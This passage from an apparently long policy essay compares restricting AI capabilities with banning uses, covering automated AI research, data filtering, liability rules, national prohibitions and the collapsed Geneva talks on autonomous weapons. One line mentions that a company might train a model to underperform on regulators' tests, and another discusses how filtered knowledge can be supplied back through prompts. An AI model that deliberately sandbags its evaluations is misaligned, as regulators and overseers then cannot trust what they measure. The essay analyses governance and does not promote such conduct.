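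### Using AI to do AI research

Automated AI research is the main exception, because models that write training code or run experiments improve the component technology itself. Banning this use could have a very large effect, but the formula predicts none when a company does the research internally, because the use earns nothing directly and its share of revenue is zero. An effective ban would slow a laboratory by a third if AI help lets it progress 1.5 times as fast as its staff could alone, and by two thirds if the help triples its speed.

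Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, an unfinished note from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, treats AI research as the most worrying thing AI could do. Once AI can do all of the research, each improvement brings the next one sooner, so progress could become extremely fast. There might then be little time between systems that are easy to control and systems that are not. A company or country could also turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

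*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a further reason to prevent such systems from existing at all. Governments could restrain AI by capping the computing power used in a training run, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less. Estimates of the reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so a cap would soon need limits on research as well.

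Governments might be able to track the people who do this research, because relatively few can advance the frontier. Tracking copies of a model that does the research would be much harder, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. Even if a government deleted the model, it could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

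These arguments favour restricting the capability rather than relying on an application ban. If companies may build models that can automate AI research but may not use them for it, anyone who breaks the rule will have the capability ready to use. This overhang would be more serious than any in the seven cases, because a company that broke the ban could immediately start improving its own models, whereas a city that lifts its ban on facial recognition just gets better software.

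### What the ban would cover

A narrow ban could forbid AI systems from carrying out research projects without a person directing them. Companies might evade it by having an employee approve each of the system's suggestions. A broad ban could forbid AI companies from using AI in any part of their research. It would take coding assistants away from their programmers and affect the common practice of using one model to write or grade training examples for another. Most of the work that matters lies between these extremes, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it, and choosing what to try next.

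Forethought proposes restricting capabilities instead. An international project would have a monopoly on training AI systems that use more than a certain amount of computing power and are meant to automate machine learning research or chip design. It would also have a monopoly on other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes.

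The note describes two ways to write the rule. The first would require a company to get permission for any training run above the threshold. Regulators would grant it only if they trusted the company and it accepted oversight and agreed not to make its models meaningfully better at AI research. The second would not require permission, but would make it illegal to train a system above the threshold that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. Forethought considers the first more restrictive and the second riskier.

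A reader commenting on the note asks how anyone could draw a bright line around AI that can "meaningfully" do AI research. Forethought answers that financial fraud is illegal even though the law can't list every form of it. The comparison is only partly helpful, because fraud usually involves a victim who lost money and a person who meant to deceive, while AI research draws mostly on programming, mathematics and experimental design, which developers have good reasons to improve for other customers.

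If developers can't make a model worse at AI research without also making it worse at programming, the restriction would cost them far more than an application ban. Anthropic, for example, would risk at least the 18% of its revenue that came from Claude Code. Forethought expects companies to obey partly because they could still make large profits from permitted systems, but that depends on developers being able to separate the two abilities, and nobody seems to have shown that they can.

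### Whether anyone could enforce it inside a company

Automated research is hard to see from outside because it takes place on a company's own computers, without customers who might complain or a product that inspectors could buy. Biopreparat's weapons work was similarly hard to see. But only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs, so regulators could watch each one closely. Forethought suggests testing models at regular intervals during training, or requiring companies to employ supervisors from the international project. Employees could report violations, and the penalties could include prison or losing the right to train models.

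Regulators would probably find it easier to check what a model can do than what a company does with it. They can give the model research tasks and score the results, although a company might train it to do badly on the test. To check how the company uses the model, regulators would have to go through enormous numbers of records and decide whether each piece of code was for AI research or for an ordinary product. Barnett mentions two technical alternatives, detecting prohibited work on the chips or verifying that they run only approved models. Both would have to cover even small groups of chips if a dangerous model already existed.

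Forethought seems optimistic in considering the incentive to cheat weak. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing is that AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build it. A rule that covered all the rivals would remove much of that pressure, as the Montreal Protocol made it easier for DuPont to give up CFCs. If the rule covered only American companies, they would still have to worry about Chinese ones.

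### Rules on uses and rules on capabilities

Researchers who agree that some AI uses are dangerous still disagree about where governments should step in. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) recommends regulating uses and their consequences. An AI system built only to screen tenants or score loans raises a fairly predictable set of concerns, such as discrimination and the right to an explanation. A general-purpose model can do that work and also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. Each of these uses can go wrong in a different way, so a rule on the model has no single harm to prevent.

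Regulators who try to write such a rule anyway tend to rely on properties common to all uses of the model, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. These are easy to measure but are little help in predicting whether a landlord will use the model to discriminate. General-purpose models are also harder to test. Engineers can check a loan-scoring system against loans whose outcomes they know, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check, and its scores on standard tests may not predict how well it performs in real use.

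Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, accept that restricting capabilities can harm legitimate users more than criminals, which they call an unfavourable Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In their account, somebody acquires the capabilities needed for misuse, carries it out and causes harm, and then society responds. A government can intervene at any of these steps. They think it should restrict capabilities when intervening later would offer too little protection, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be narrow enough to spare most legitimate uses.

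AI-written scam emails tailored to a particular victim show why the third condition matters. A model that can write a convincing email to a customer can also write one to a victim, so a restriction would almost inevitably harm ordinary users. Email providers can also use language models to detect these scams. New toxins fit the conditions better, because they could kill many people before anyone responded, and few customers need a model to design them.

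A government can also restrict something else the misuse requires, besides AI. A person who has designed a toxin still has to make it, and export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention limit access to the ingredients. Wang and colleagues similarly want regulators to look at the whole chain of events that leads to harm, not just the AI system. Controls on ingredients suit differential development well because they leave developers free to improve the model.

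The two papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Wang and colleagues would use measures such as computing power sparingly but would not rule them out, and Anderljung and Hazell would restrict capabilities only in certain cases. They differ on how often the later controls fail. If an employer uses AI to reject applicants unfairly, a regulator can identify the employer and a court can award compensation. That approach is of little use against an anonymous person with an engineered virus. It also suits automated AI research poorly, because the worry is what the resulting systems might do, and by then it may be too late to regulate the research.

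### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Developers can restrict some capabilities by leaving the relevant material out of a model's training data. Anderljung and Hazell mention early examples from image generation. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of DALL-E 2, and the second version of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable model, also left out sexual material. This method is useful for downloadable models because users can't easily restore knowledge that the model never acquired, whereas in early versions of Stable Diffusion they could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

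The best-known test of the method on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material that could help someone make biological weapons removed. To filter the text, they flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a program to select which flagged documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

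The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had learned the material and then received safety training. But they could still use dangerous information included in a request, so a filtered model with access to a search engine might be much less safe.

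These models were small by current standards, and a larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering also makes models less useful to defenders, such as vaccine researchers, who may need the same knowledge as an attacker. But the experiment suggests that a developer can limit one dangerous capability without slowing general progress, which application bans mostly can't do.

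Filtering training data should work best when the danger depends on specialized facts, which a model doesn't need to make sexual images. Filtering is even less promising for keeping a model from doing AI research. A developer could remove papers on machine learning, but the model would still learn programming and statistics from other sources, and the developer would presumably want it to.

### Slowing adoption while society learns

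In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman use a mathematical model to ask how fast society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might prove disastrous. Each sector of the economy can use the old technology or the new one. Nobody knows at the start whether the new one is dangerous. If it is, a disaster eventually reveals the danger, and some sectors that adopted it may be unable to switch back.

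Waiting is valuable in this model because every year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 30% chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without one, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4%. The more damage a disaster would do in a sector, the lower this risk should be before that sector adopts the technology.

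Faster progress can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. A more productive technology offers larger gains, but if the potential damage grows along with productivity, and is large enough, society has more to lose from adopting too soon. Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on all uses would slow them down, but it generally isn't enough, because it treats risky and safe sectors the same.

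This is a good argument for temporary application bans in sectors such as weapons or power grids. It fits AI less well because companies replace their models several times a year. Five years without serious problems are reassuring if the technology stays the same, but a good record with an old model is weaker evidence about a more capable one. Acemoglu and Lensman's policy would protect the risky sectors while society learns, but it would not delay the next advance, because developers would still be free to build more capable models.

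### Speeding up helpful AI or closing off general intelligence

Forethought also wants governments to speed up AI that helps people cope with rapid change. Examples include AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, education, and finding agreements that benefit both sides of a negotiation. Governments could fund these systems with grants or prizes, promise to buy a system that meets a certain standard, or build them in the international project. Forethought criticizes earlier proposals to give such a project control of all frontier development, because this would have held back the most helpful systems along with the most dangerous.

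Unlike bans, subsidies meant to change the order of inventions don't require anyone to detect violations. Companies might also resist the restrictions less if they could still work at the frontier. Governments outside the project would have less reason to build rival systems if they could share most of its benefits. But a system that gives excellent policy advice probably needs much of the same general reasoning as one that does AI research. Forethought acknowledges that outsiders might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with further training. If that is easy, subsidies for helpful AI could also speed up dangerous AI.

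*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for a much broader limit. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that a system lacking any one of these can remain a tool. A chess program can beat any human and still be a tool because it does only one thing, and a general assistant can be useful while a person supervises it. Aguirre wants governments to block systems that have all three properties and encourage "Tool AI", which he says could still transform medicine, science and education.

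Governments would measure the computing power companies use to train and run models, and would set hard caps for both. Because only a few companies make the specialized chips, governments could build the limits into the hardware. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, while developers of more limited systems would be protected from such claims. Developers would also have to provide strong guarantees of safety before building the most powerful systems.

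The liability rule is the part of this plan most likely to redirect research. It would make general, autonomous systems more expensive to develop than narrow ones, so investors would have a reason to move their money without a regulator telling them where. The caps, which restrict inputs, would slow dangerous systems more reliably than an application ban, but a cap low enough to prevent superintelligence might also prevent some useful tools.

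The market has moved towards autonomy since Aguirre wrote. Anthropic's Claude Cowork can open files, move between applications and finish multi-step tasks, and in September 2026 the company began merging it with its regular chatbot, as Rijo reports. A rule against autonomous general systems would now take away products that people pay for. That makes the restriction harder to adopt, though it would affect research more than a ban on a minor use would.

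### What twenty jurisdictions have prohibited

Governments have so far mostly restricted uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, draft laws, guidelines and strategies in places without a frontier developer, including the European Union, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. It found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The survey uses data up to July 2026. It excludes autonomous weapons, as well as the United States and China, where companies train most of the leading models.

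Many of these prohibitions have little force. About half of those on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, whose entries include advisory ethical principles. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a level of capability at which it takes effect, so a developer could not test a model to find out whether a prohibition applied to it.

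Schwab and colleagues report that 56% of the 127 prohibitions don't specify who would notice a violation. Among the rest, over half rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name anyone else. Absolute bans are less likely than conditional ones to include a way to detect violations, and 27 of the 39 include none. This is because they mostly appear in criminal laws and ethics charters, which depend on complaints or ordinary policing.

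The prohibitions also concentrate on harms that the law already covered, such as sexual images of children. The survey found only one on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking. Schwab and colleagues conclude that an international agreement on the most dangerous capabilities would have little national law to build on. National security law, which the survey did not cover, may contain some rules on these subjects.

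A country without a leading developer may have good reason to focus on regulating uses, because it can fine a local company for misusing a model but has much less power over the foreign company that trained it. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork for each market, in which case rules on uses would not steer the model at all. They also cite a counterargument about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code may follow it worldwide.

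### Autonomous weapons and the precedent of blinding lasers

Campaigners have for years sought a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. One possible model is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United Nations agreement under which governments are discussing autonomous weapons. The protocol also shows how narrowly governments can write a ban on an application.

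The protocol bans only lasers designed to blind, so armies may still use others to measure distances, guide bombs and disable the sensors on enemy equipment. These lasers may sometimes blind a soldier by accident, but armies must take precautions to avoid it. Governments therefore gave up very little, because they could keep every military laser they already relied on and had other ways to put enemy soldiers out of action.

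A treaty on autonomous weapons could draw a similar line, forbidding machines that decide by themselves to attack people but allowing drones that a person controls, software that points out possible targets, and defences that shoot down incoming missiles. The ban would probably have little effect on the components, because makers of cars, delivery robots and phones also need software that recognizes objects and would keep paying for it.

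The comparison with lasers is otherwise less encouraging. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so armies have a strong reason to want a drone that can finish an attack alone, and nobody had a comparable reason to want a blinding laser. Anderljung and Hazell noted in 2023 that autonomous weapons might already have been used in Ukraine and Libya.

Compliance would also be harder to check than it is for lasers. An inspector can examine a laser weapon, and its power and wavelength give some indication of its purpose. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. A government could therefore respect the treaty in peacetime and convert its drones almost immediately when a war began.

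The ban could still redirect some military research. Armies that had to keep a person in control would have more reason to pay for radio links that resist jamming and for displays that help one operator supervise several drones. The ban might also discourage weapons for which human approval would be impractical, such as very large swarms. Both effects would depend on how many of the main military powers joined.

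The convention's 128 members have not agreed even to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss what could become the basis of an agreement, according to *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), which was written before the meeting. The talks collapsed after Russia objected, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's account, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). More than 100 countries wanted a new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

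The talks ended after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. Members accepted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) both attribute the result to American as well as Russian opposition. The law professor Andreas Ziegler calls the outcome a minimal consensus (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the discussions will continue until 2028.

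Countries that want a binding treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They would not need Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to follow the treaty. The landmine treaty still reduced the trade in mines and made them less respectable, even among some governments that never joined. Autonomous weapons might be harder to stigmatize, because the public can recognize a landmine but can't tell from a photograph of a drone whether a person chose its target.
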